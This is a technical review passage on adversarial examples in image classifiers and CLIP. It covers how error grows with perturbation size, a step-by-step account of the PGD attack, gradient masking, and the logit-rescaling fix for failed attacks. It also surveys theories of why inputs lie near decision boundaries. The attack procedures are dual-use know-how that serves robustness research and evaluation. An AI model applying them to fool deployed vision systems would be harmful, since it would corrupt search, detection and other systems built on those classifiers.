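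Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, proved that for a continuous data density, the adversarial error per unit of ε tends to the integral of the density along the whole boundary as ε goes to zero. The result uses Euclidean distance and Gamma-convergence, a type of convergence designed for minimisation problems. The theorem also covers densities that jump, but it requires the density to stay above some positive minimum throughout the region, so some data always lies at the boundary.

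Under a max-norm budget, an attack's advantage over random noise widens the strip around a flat boundary by the same factor, so the advantage affects A but not B.

An example adapted from Bungert and Stinson shows why the adversarial error should not be read without the clean error. Suppose one class is spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 0 and the other over the interval from 0 to 1. With the boundary at 0, the clean error is zero and a budget of ε adds an error of ε. If the boundary moves to a small positive δ, any budget ε below δ adds only half as much error, ε/2. But the move also causes a clean error of δ/2, which brings the robust error to (δ + ε)/2, above the original ε. The adversarial error is smaller only because the classifier already misclassifies the points just below the new boundary, so attacking them adds no error.

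Error need not grow linearly at first if no data lies near the decision boundary. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes networks trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions. These networks still make errors, but the Euclidean distances from ordinary points to the nearest error are tightly concentrated around their average. The error curve for such a network therefore stays low until the budget approaches that average, then rises abruptly. Real image classifiers, by contrast, misclassify a noticeable share of ordinary pictures. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* that misclassified pictures lie closer to the boundary, on average, than correctly classified ones. With many misclassified pictures close to the boundary, some correctly classified pictures are very likely close to it too.

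Cubuk and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are common because many pictures have small logit gaps, which they interpreted as inherent uncertainty in the network's predictions. The exponent does not establish this, because it does not show how much of A comes from frequent near-ties (a large C) and how much from logits that change quickly (a large G).

### The entropy penalty

Cubuk and colleagues tried to lower the error by making near-ties rarer. They added λ times the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, to the training loss, where pᵢ is the probability the network computes for class i from its logits. They used λ = 4.5 on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable, so the added term penalises uncertain answers and encourages larger logit gaps.

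The gaps did grow, and fewer MNIST digits had nearly tied logits, although the densities near a tie still followed the same powers as before. White-box attacks towards the least likely class also succeeded less often. The CIFAR-10 network kept its clean accuracy of 94%, while one MNIST network lost 0.8 points. But the penalty did not significantly improve robustness to black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot use the target's own gradients and may instead take them from a separately trained network.

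The formula for the threshold shows how this can happen. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the gap ten times as large, but it also makes the logits respond ten times as fast to a perturbation. The threshold Δ₁₂/G and the network's decisions stay the same, while the entropy falls sharply. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly note that rescaling all the weights by a constant changes the loss but not the classifications. A network can therefore satisfy the entropy penalty without moving its decision boundary away from any picture.

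If the boundary had moved away, black-box attacks should have failed more often too. The white-box gain more likely came from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become unreliable for finding adversarial examples that still exist. Masking is especially effective against a one-step attack, which cannot correct a bad step. It was common among defences of the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found it in seven of nine defences accepted at one conference.

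Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) recount in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* that label smoothing, which makes networks less confident by discouraging extreme probabilities, also appeared at first to improve robustness. Several later studies found that it obscured the gradients and resisted only a few attacks. Raising and lowering confidence produced the same apparent benefit, so confidence itself was probably not the cause.

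Cubuk and colleagues then turned to network design, using an automated search that trained 9,360 small CIFAR-10 networks for ten epochs (passes through the training data) each and attacked them with FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose strongly with clean accuracy but was only weakly related to the number of weights. Even among networks with clean accuracy above 85%, accuracy under attack varied by 22 points. A second search, which trained its networks on PGD examples, found a design that reached 50.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' network (50.0%), but with higher clean accuracy (93.2% against 87.3%).

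### Later tests of the law

Later measurements show that the size of the logit gap is a poor guide to robustness when comparing different networks. Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the decision boundary throughout ordinary training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The average max-norm distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even while the network's accuracy was still improving. Seguin and colleagues found that logit gaps grow during ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The gaps therefore grow while the pictures move closer to the boundary, which is possible only if the logits become more sensitive to perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise found that gaining the last few points of accuracy required considerably larger gradients and severely damaged the network's robustness.

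Adversarial training has the opposite effect. Seguin and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one trained normally and one adversarially, using two strong attacks in succession.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Typical logit gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 0.0% | Large |
| Adversarial | 74.0% | 41.5% | Small, most often near zero |

Near-ties cannot be the main reason ordinary networks are so much easier to attack, because the adversarially trained network had more of them. In A = C·G, adversarial training increased C, the density of near-ties, but must have reduced G by much more, which agrees with the earlier finding that such training mainly shrinks the gradient. Seguin and colleagues concluded that simple penalties on the logits are unlikely to make a network robust.

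Within a single adversarially trained network, however, Seguin and colleagues found that pictures with large gaps were much more likely to withstand the attack. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues tested this on 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each of the 10,000 test pictures, they used an attack to estimate the max-norm distance to the nearest change of label. They then checked whether ranking the pictures by logit gap gave the same order as ranking them by this distance.

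They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. If there were no ties, the picture with the larger gap also had the larger distance in 84% to 92% of pairs. Replacing each picture's closing speed with an average is therefore a reasonable approximation in these networks, at least for ranking pictures. The approximation would fail badly if the speeds varied widely and were unrelated to the gap.

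The two exceptions, with τ values of 0.28 and 0.43, both came from training methods that try to increase the distances directly. They were not unusually fragile, and across all the networks the strength of the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the distances from the internal features of these two classifiers, τ rose to 0.57 and 0.62, so the features contained more information about the distances than the logit gaps did. The experiments leave out undefended networks, in which nearly every picture lies so close to the boundary that the ranking has little practical use.

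Error also grows almost linearly in adversarially trained networks, over a much wider range of budgets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacks of 8/255.

| Budget | Accuracy | Adversarial error | Average error added per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 0% | – |
| 8/255 | 53% | 34% | 4.3 points |
| 16/255 | 18% | 69% | 4.3 points |
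| 32/255 | 1% | 86% | 2.7 points |

Between 8/255 and 16/255 the error slightly more than doubled, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.02. It then flattened because few correct answers remained. *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (2021) also reports a roughly linear fall in accuracy for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under 20 steps of PGD.

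The small-budget argument does not predict growth this steady up to 16/255. A positive density at zero guarantees a straight line only at the very start of the curve. The line continues only if the pictures' distances are spread almost evenly over the first 16 brightness levels, and neither the logit argument nor the geometric one explains why they would be.

The slope varies far more between networks than the exponent does. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* reports that an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 62% to 35% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. It lost an average of about 7 percentage points per brightness level, compared with an initial 50 to 125 points per level in the networks of Cubuk and colleagues.

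## Larger budgets: iterative attacks make undefended networks fail almost always

If the error of an undefended ImageNet network kept growing at its initial rate, it would reach its ceiling by a budget of about 2/255. FGSM does not raise the error that high. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used FGSM on Inception v3, a photograph classifier, and found an error of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. At the same budgets, attacks that take many small steps can make the network misclassify nearly every picture.

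### How PGD works

PGD repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry and colleagues write one step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(gₜ)),

where xₜ is the picture after t steps, gₜ is the gradient of the loss at that picture, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. The full attack goes as follows:

1. **Random start.** The attacker adds a random amount between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
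2. **Signed gradient step.** The attacker computes the gradient at the current picture and moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. **Projection.** If a value is now more than ε from its original, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed value. Values below 0 or above 255 also go back into range.
4. **Repetition.** The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
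5. **Restarts.** The attacker runs the whole procedure again from other random starts and counts the picture as misclassified if any run fools the network.

Suppose a pixel value is 100 and the budget is 8/255, so the value must stay between 92 and 108. It starts at a randomly chosen 103, and steps of 2 move it to 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. If changes to the other pixels have by then reversed the gradient for this one, the following step lowers the value to 106. FGSM would have moved it to 92 or 108 in a single step and stopped.

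An iterative attack needs steps small enough to follow changes in the loss, and enough of them to cross the allowed region. In their hardest PGD test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of 2/255 each. To test other budgets, they took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100. These add up to 2.5ε, enough to cross the region (2ε wide) and still move along its edge.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced a close forerunner of PGD, the basic iterative method, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. The method starts from the original picture instead of a random point and changes each pixel value by one level per step, taking 10 steps for a budget of 8/255.

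An attack that only raises the loss could get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change raises it further. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 pictures. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the region, but the final losses for each picture were very similar, so it mattered little which maximum a run reached. The experiment cannot rule out a rare, much higher maximum that gradient steps do not reach.

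Restarting an attack adds little against undefended networks. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 3/255. Its accuracy was 10.7% after one run of PGD and 8.6% after 100 runs.

### Why one large step overshoots

FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the original image and then moves the full budget in that direction. The linear approximation usually fails within a fraction of a brightness level, so at 8/255 the measured slope is no longer accurate for most of the step. The loss can stop rising or even fall along the way.

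Kurakin and colleagues recorded such a fall in error with a one-step attack towards the class that Inception v3 ranked last. The network's accuracy was 27.2% at 8/255 but 29.5% at 16/255, so at least 2.3% of the pictures were misclassified after the smaller step and correctly classified after the larger one. The true error never falls as the budget grows, so the larger step was a worse attack.

PGD can change direction between steps. Mądry and colleagues found that its perturbations aligned less with the initial gradient as the budget grew. Some partly opposed that gradient, so a linear approximation at the original image would have predicted a lower loss. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so the choice between them hardly affects the start of the error curve.

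FGSM reaches an error of almost 100% only at a budget of about 128/255. Kurakin and colleagues note that it adds noise of the full permitted size to the whole picture, and at such large budgets people cannot recognise the picture either. Iterative attacks make finer changes that leave the content visible.

Mądry and colleagues compared the two attacks at 8/255 on two ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, a simple ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide.

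| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |

The wide network still classified almost a third of the test pictures correctly under FGSM. PGD fooled it on most of those pictures, at least 29.2% of the whole test set, so testing with FGSM alone would make the network seem far more robust than it is.

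But taking more steps does not guarantee a strong attack. Kurakin and colleagues tried two iterative attacks on Inception v3, whose accuracy on clean images was 78.3%. The basic iterative method moves an image away from its correct class, and the other attack moves it towards the class the network considers least likely. Both used the same step size and number of steps.

| Budget | One step towards the least likely class | Many steps away from the correct class | Many steps towards the least likely class |
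|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30.8% | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4/255 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8/255 | 27.2% | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16/255 | 29.5% | 25.9% | 0.7% |

The table gives the network's accuracy under each attack. The basic iterative method stalled with accuracy at about 26%, hardly lower than after a single step. The other attack caused errors on almost all the pictures that the basic method had missed, so the stall reflects a weak attack rather than a robust network. PGD also usually pushes a picture away from its correct class, and it defeats undefended ImageNet networks, so that approach is not flawed in principle.

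### The curve from 0 to 8/255

Croce and Hein give the most detailed measurements of the steep part of the curve. They attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with eight convolutional layers and a clean error of 10.8%, using the first 1,000 test images. They ran PGD, DeepFool, the iterative Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA), and their own Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB).

FAB works like DeepFool but pulls each step towards the original picture, and after crossing the decision boundary it moves back to look for a smaller perturbation. Since it estimates each picture's minimum adversarial distance, one run gives the error at every budget, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each. With 100 starts per picture, PGD took almost nine hours to cover five budgets, and FAB took less than three and a half hours. FAB later became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the standard test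 of robust accuracy.

| Attack | 1/255 | 1.5/255 | 2/255 | 2.5/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAA, 50 starts | 35.9% | 39.2% | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.6% |
| DeepFool | 37.4% | 50.7% | 62.7% | 73.6% | 81.0% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 44.4% | 62.6% | 77.1% | 86.0% | 91.4% |
| FAB, 100 starts | 44.3% | 62.6% | 78.8% | 88.2% | 94.6% |

The highest figure in each column is the best estimate of the robust error. This estimate rises by about 34 percentage points over the first brightness level, another 34 over the second and only 16 over the third. The near-proportional growth seen at very small budgets continues until the error reaches almost 80%.

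Half the pictures fail at about 1.2/255 on this network. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) found an even steeper curve in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* for an ordinarily trained ResNet-56 with a clean accuracy of 92.6%. For each picture, they searched for the smallest budget at which the basic iterative method fooled the network. The median was 0.002 of the pixel range, or about 0.5/255, and accuracy at 8/255 was 0.0%. With FGSM, the median was 0.005, or 1.3/255, and 21.6% of the pictures survived at 8/255. FGSM is the weaker attack, so it makes the network look more than twice as robust at the median, and accuracy levels off when it should fall to zero.

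On ImageNet photographs, the error can rise steeply over less than one brightness level. Croce and Hein attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". The error was 25% at 0.25/255, 62% at 0.5/255, 88% at 0.75/255, 96% at 1/255 and 99% at 1.25/255. This agrees with the extrapolation from very small budgets, although that extrapolation was for all 1,000 classes.

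The following table puts the results together. Most of the budgets are linear interpolations between measured points.

| Undefended network | Half the pictures fail | 95% of the pictures fail |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 16/255 | 27/255 |
| CIFAR-10, eight convolutional layers | 1.2/255 | just over 3/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.5/255 | by 8/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.4/255 | 1/255 |
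| ImageNet, Inception v3 | below 2/255 | just over 4/255 |

The Inception v3 figures come from the 2016 attack towards the least likely class. That attack changed pixels by whole brightness levels, so it took only a few steps at the smallest budgets. A modern attack would probably give lower figures.

MNIST is much harder to attack than the other datasets. A CIFAR-10 picture has about four times as many values as an MNIST digit, so the √n argument predicts that fooling a network on CIFAR-10 takes about half the budget, but the budget that fools half the pictures is at least 14 times smaller than on MNIST. Most of the difference must come from something other than the number of values, and digits have the advantage of being almost pure black and white. Even so, an undefended MNIST network fails almost completely at about a third of the customary budget of 76.5/255.

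An attack can make the network fail almost always without access to its gradients. Dong and colleagues also used 𝒩Attack, which uses only the network's output scores and may query it up to 20,000 times per picture. It matched the basic iterative method, with a median of 0.002 and 0.0% accuracy at 8/255. But the attacker needs some information about the particular network. When they made the perturbations on a different, adversarially trained network, the ResNet-56 kept at least 70% accuracy at 8/255.

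### Whether scale or pretraining moves the curve

These networks are small by current standards, and most learned from about a million labelled pictures or fewer. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures paired with captions. It turns a picture and a piece of text into lists of numbers and measures how well they match. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. It can do this even for classes it wasn't trained to recognise, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

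The attack works as before, with CLIP's match scores serving as logits. The attacker follows the gradient of the loss back through the image encoder to the pixels. Most of these tests use the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches, here 32×32 pixels each, and relates them to one another.

In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) attacked this model on 13 image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and sets of pets, flowers, cars and satellite images. They used PGD with a random start and ten steps of one level each. At a budget of 4/255, average accuracy fell from 62.57% to 0.11%. Accuracy was 0.00% on seven of the datasets and at most 0.59% on the others.

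In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) tested the same model at several budgets, again with ten steps of PGD, and averaged the results over 12 sets.

| Budget | Average accuracy of undefended CLIP |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66.52% |
| 1/255 | 3.40% |
| 4/255 | 0.07% |
| 8/255 | 0.03% |
| 16/255 | 0.02% |

At 1/255, CLIP kept only about one in twenty of its correct answers. The undefended ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet had almost the same accuracy at that budget (3.6%), although CLIP learned from more than 300 times as many pictures. The comparison is rough because the classification tasks differ, but it gives no sign that pretraining on this scale helps a network withstand even one more brightness level of perturbation. Malik and colleagues note that engineers reuse CLIP's image encoder in systems for search, object detection and other tasks, so a perturbation that corrupts its output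 can disrupt those systems too.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and measured how often an attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On average, this success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. Their fitted line for data falls from about 36% for the smallest datasets to 23% for the largest. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so part of the apparent benefit of data may come from model size.

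None of these attacks used gradients, however. Zimmerli and colleagues averaged over random perturbations, two kinds of overlaid geometric mask, pasted objects, corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions of the same subjects. They set no limit on how much a picture could change. The results measure a model's robustness to visible changes chosen without using its weights. The error curve depends on the smallest harmful perturbation, which may lie in a direction that these tests don't cover.

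A network can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a faint gradient attack. A larger model could therefore become much better at recognising masked or blurred objects while perturbations of at most 1/255 could still make it misclassify every image. The scaling result helps predict failures in bad weather or unusual settings, but it can't be used to estimate robust accuracy at 4/255.

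Experiments that do use gradients show a small benefit from size. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has on the order of a hundred times as many weights as their simple one, and kept 3.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 0.8% for the smaller network. Both are so close to total failure at this perturbation size that a modest shift in the error curve would hardly change their accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues made Inception v3 deeper and tested it from 2/255 upwards, where there was more room for improvement. Its accuracy rose by two to three points, but the comparison used only one-step attacks, which miss many errors.

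Scale would have to help a great deal to matter at the customary budgets. Half the Restricted ImageNet pictures failed at about 0.4/255, so every distance would have to grow about tenfold for half of them to still be classified correctly at 4/255. Doubling all the distances would only raise the budget at which error reaches 99% from 1.25/255 to 2.5/255. The CLIP results don't show whether the largest undefended models do somewhat better at 1/255, because ViT-B/32 is among the smallest versions of CLIP.

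### Survival as a sign of a faulty attack

Researchers who propose a defence usually also report the undefended network's accuracy, as both CLIP papers do. That accuracy is close to zero at 4/255 or 8/255, so almost any accuracy the defended network keeps under a sound attack is a gain from the defence. The comparison also helps check the attack. If an ordinary CIFAR-10 network appears to keep 40% accuracy at 8/255, a mistake in the attack is far more likely than a robust network.

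Some published attacks fail this check. On Croce and Hein's undefended CIFAR-10 network, DAA left 54.4% accuracy at 3/255, ten times as much as FAB did. On an undefended Restricted ImageNet network at 1.25/255, DAA left 38.2%, while PGD and FAB each left 1.0%.

No network could be as robust as some results suggest. Mądry and colleagues mention a defence that kept 70% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.7 of the pixel range. At that budget, the grey-square attack alone limits the true accuracy to 10% when there are ten equally common classes.

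Croce and Hein identified the cause of one PGD failure. In 2020, Pang and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss but without adversarial training. Standard PGD at 8/255 left it with 90.2% accuracy. Pang and colleagues knew that the usual loss suited their network badly, and had instead reported 31.4% accuracy under PGD with their own loss.

The trouble was the size of the logits. PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. When the correct logit is far above the others, that probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient and its sign then become zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. Dividing all the logits by a million restores the gradient without changing any of the network's answers.

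| Attack at 8/255 | Step size | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original logits | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD, original logits | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | none to set | 0.3% |

FAB avoids the problem because it uses the gradients of differences between logits, and only the direction of those gradients affects where it steps. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD with a step size of ε/10 found almost as many errors as FAB. So an attack that breaks an undefended network can still fail on a network trained in another way.

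## Explanations of why almost every image lies near a decision boundary

In an undefended CIFAR-10 network, half the test pictures can lie within about one brightness level of a wrong answer. The linear argument explains how an attacker adds up thousands of tiny changes, but not why training leaves the decision boundary so close to the pictures. Researchers have proposed several explanations but haven't agreed on one. Some attribute the closeness to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or to the pictures themselves, while more recent explanations focus on how networks store what they learn.

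### High-dimensional geometry

In a space with many dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever one draws it. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the band within 0.1 of the equatorial plane holds 10% of the surface, while in 500 dimensions it holds about 97%. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. As a result, a region that covers even a small share of the sphere is close to almost every point on it.

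Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), studied this effect with two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell the spheres apart, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found misclassified points, on average 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

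They then proved a limit for every possible classifier. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average Euclidean distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The best arrangement gathers all the mistakes in a cap around one pole, but in 500 dimensions a cap with 1% of the surface reaches to within 0.10 of the equator. An error rate of 1% therefore puts the nearest mistake about 0.10 away on average. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below two in a million. Networks of three different designs came close to this limit.

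The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes, and such classifiers exist for this dataset. A simple network with squared units learned to separate the spheres perfectly when given unlimited training points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack and with modest training data. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the squared-unit network to a million training points, it still passed a test on 20 million random points, although most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range needed for a perfect solution. The effects of these incorrect coefficients cancelled out on typical points, but an attacker could find the rare points where they did not.

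Real pictures need not behave like points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes for MNIST from the digits that lay furthest along a direction in which digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to a mistake was only 1.3. An error rate of about 1% therefore does not force digits to lie as close to a mistake as they do in practice.

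Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with a generative model, a function that turns d random numbers into a picture. They assumed that the function is smooth: moving the random numbers by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt. If no class covers more than half the pictures, then for any classifier the share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is at least

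1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L, this share is 83%. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of 2L is 20% of that length when d = 100, but only 2% when d = 10,000.

Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit with real networks, using a generative model that turns 100 random numbers into CIFAR-10-style pictures. The table gives the perturbation size sufficient to change the labels of a quarter of the pictures, as a share of a picture's typical length.

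| Classifier | Perturbation size |
|---|---|
| Any classifier, according to the limit | at most 10% |
| Adversarially trained wide ResNet | 0.20% |
| Undefended VGG | 0.023% |
| Undefended wide ResNet | 0.020% |

The undefended wide ResNet was 500 times more fragile than the limit on robustness requires. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that this limit is too high, because they estimated smoothness cautiously. Even so, adversarial training increased the distance to the decision boundary tenfold on the same images, so the undefended network was more fragile than geometry requires.

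The proof covers every way of assigning labels to pictures, including human vision, so if a smooth, high-dimensional generative model produced natural images, small perturbations would fool people too. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if human vision resists small perturbations, no such model can describe natural images. Their own model is still consistent with robust human vision because it uses only 100 random numbers, and the limit then allows large distances to a decision boundary.

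Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, worked directly with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible pictures. The chance that a random member of the class is either misclassified or within ε of a wrong answer is at least

1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

Here U is the highest density of the class divided by the density of completely random pictures. If the class is spread evenly over all possible pictures, U equals 1, and a Euclidean budget of 1 guarantees that an attack will succeed on 99.97% of the class. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that budget is the same as changing every value by 4.6 levels. In natural pictures neighbouring pixels are alike, so each class occupies a tiny part of the space and U is large, which can make the guarantee worthless.

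The same formula holds for the max-norm but gives a much weaker guarantee. At 8/255 the subtracted term is about 5 even with U = 1, so the formula only guarantees a probability above −4, which is true of any probability. To see why the bound is so weak, suppose the label depends only on whether one particular pixel is brighter than half. Only 6.3% of completely random pictures have that pixel within 8/255 of the boundary, no matter how many other pixels there are. Shafahi and colleagues obtain a more useful bound for problems with many classes, such as ImageNet.

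Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether dimension or data matters more. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels and found, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, that the extra fragility came from ordinary training rather than the number of pixels. Digits enlarged to 56×56 have 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 picture, but networks for CIFAR-10 were far more fragile with either kind of training. They attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 pictures, which lowers U.

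Adversarially trained MNIST networks had the abruptly rising error curve that concentration of measure predicts, but the curves of undefended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks climb steadily from the start. The generative model of Fawzi and colleagues can also produce a steady climb. If a flat boundary splits the random numbers in half and the smoothness limit is exact, perturbations of size L/2 can change 38% of labels, those of size L 68%, and those of size 2L 95%. This curve has about the right shape, but the predicted perturbation budgets are hundreds of times too large.

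### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected the distance to the boundary with a quantity that anyone can measure without an attack: how often a network fails on noisy copies of a picture. Suppose the boundary near a picture is flat and lies at Euclidean distance d, so that everything beyond it is an error. Mathematicians call such a region a half-space. Now add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Along the line from the picture straight to the boundary, the noise also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. It carries the picture across with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a bell-curve value lies below t standard deviations. Solving for the distance gives

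d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 of the pixel range (about 25 levels) causes errors on 1% of noisy copies of a picture, a flat decision boundary would be 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the original. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5 away, or 24 times as far. If the boundary depends equally on every pixel value, an attacker can reach it by changing each value by 0.23/√3072 = 0.0042, or 1.1 levels. So a network that classifies 99 out of 100 very noisy copies correctly can still misclassify the same picture when each pixel value changes by only about 1/255 of the range.

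Ford and colleagues tested the formula on ordinary and noise-trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most pictures lay close to the predicted relationship. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther from the pictures than predicted.

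The prediction can still be far off for individual images. When noise of σ = 0.08 was added to copies of a panda photograph, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of them "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD could choose any wrong label, it found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. How often noise produces one particular wrong label is therefore a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any kind.

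A related theorem needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a network fails on a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an image it misclassifies. A flat boundary achieves this limit exactly. The theorem applies to real photographs because it only uses the known distribution of the noise. However, it concerns the noisy copies, not the clean picture at their centre, and a network's robustness can differ between the two. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted small perturbations of clean digits better than an ordinary network but did no better under noise.

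The half-space formula predicts a whole error curve without running any attack. The share of pictures that fail within a Euclidean budget of ε should equal the share for which noise of σ = ε/2.33 or less causes a 1% error rate. Goodfellow and colleagues had gained little from training with noise, but Ford and colleagues trained with noise of up to σ = 0.4 and moved the boundary outwards, though less than adversarial training did.

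This account does not explain why networks fail under noise. Those failures are also hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

### Predictive patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues argued that the cause lies in the data, because images contain faint patterns that genuinely predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using these non-robust features. People do not recognise them, so a perturbation that swaps one class's pattern for another's looks like noise.

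Their main evidence is a relabelling experiment:

1. Train a network on ordinary labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a class at random and perturb the picture until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Replace the picture's true label with the randomly chosen class.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, then test it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks randomly labelled, because a picture of a dog may be labelled "ship". The second network still did much better than chance on ordinary test pictures. Since the visible content of the training pictures was unrelated to their new labels, Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contained useful features.

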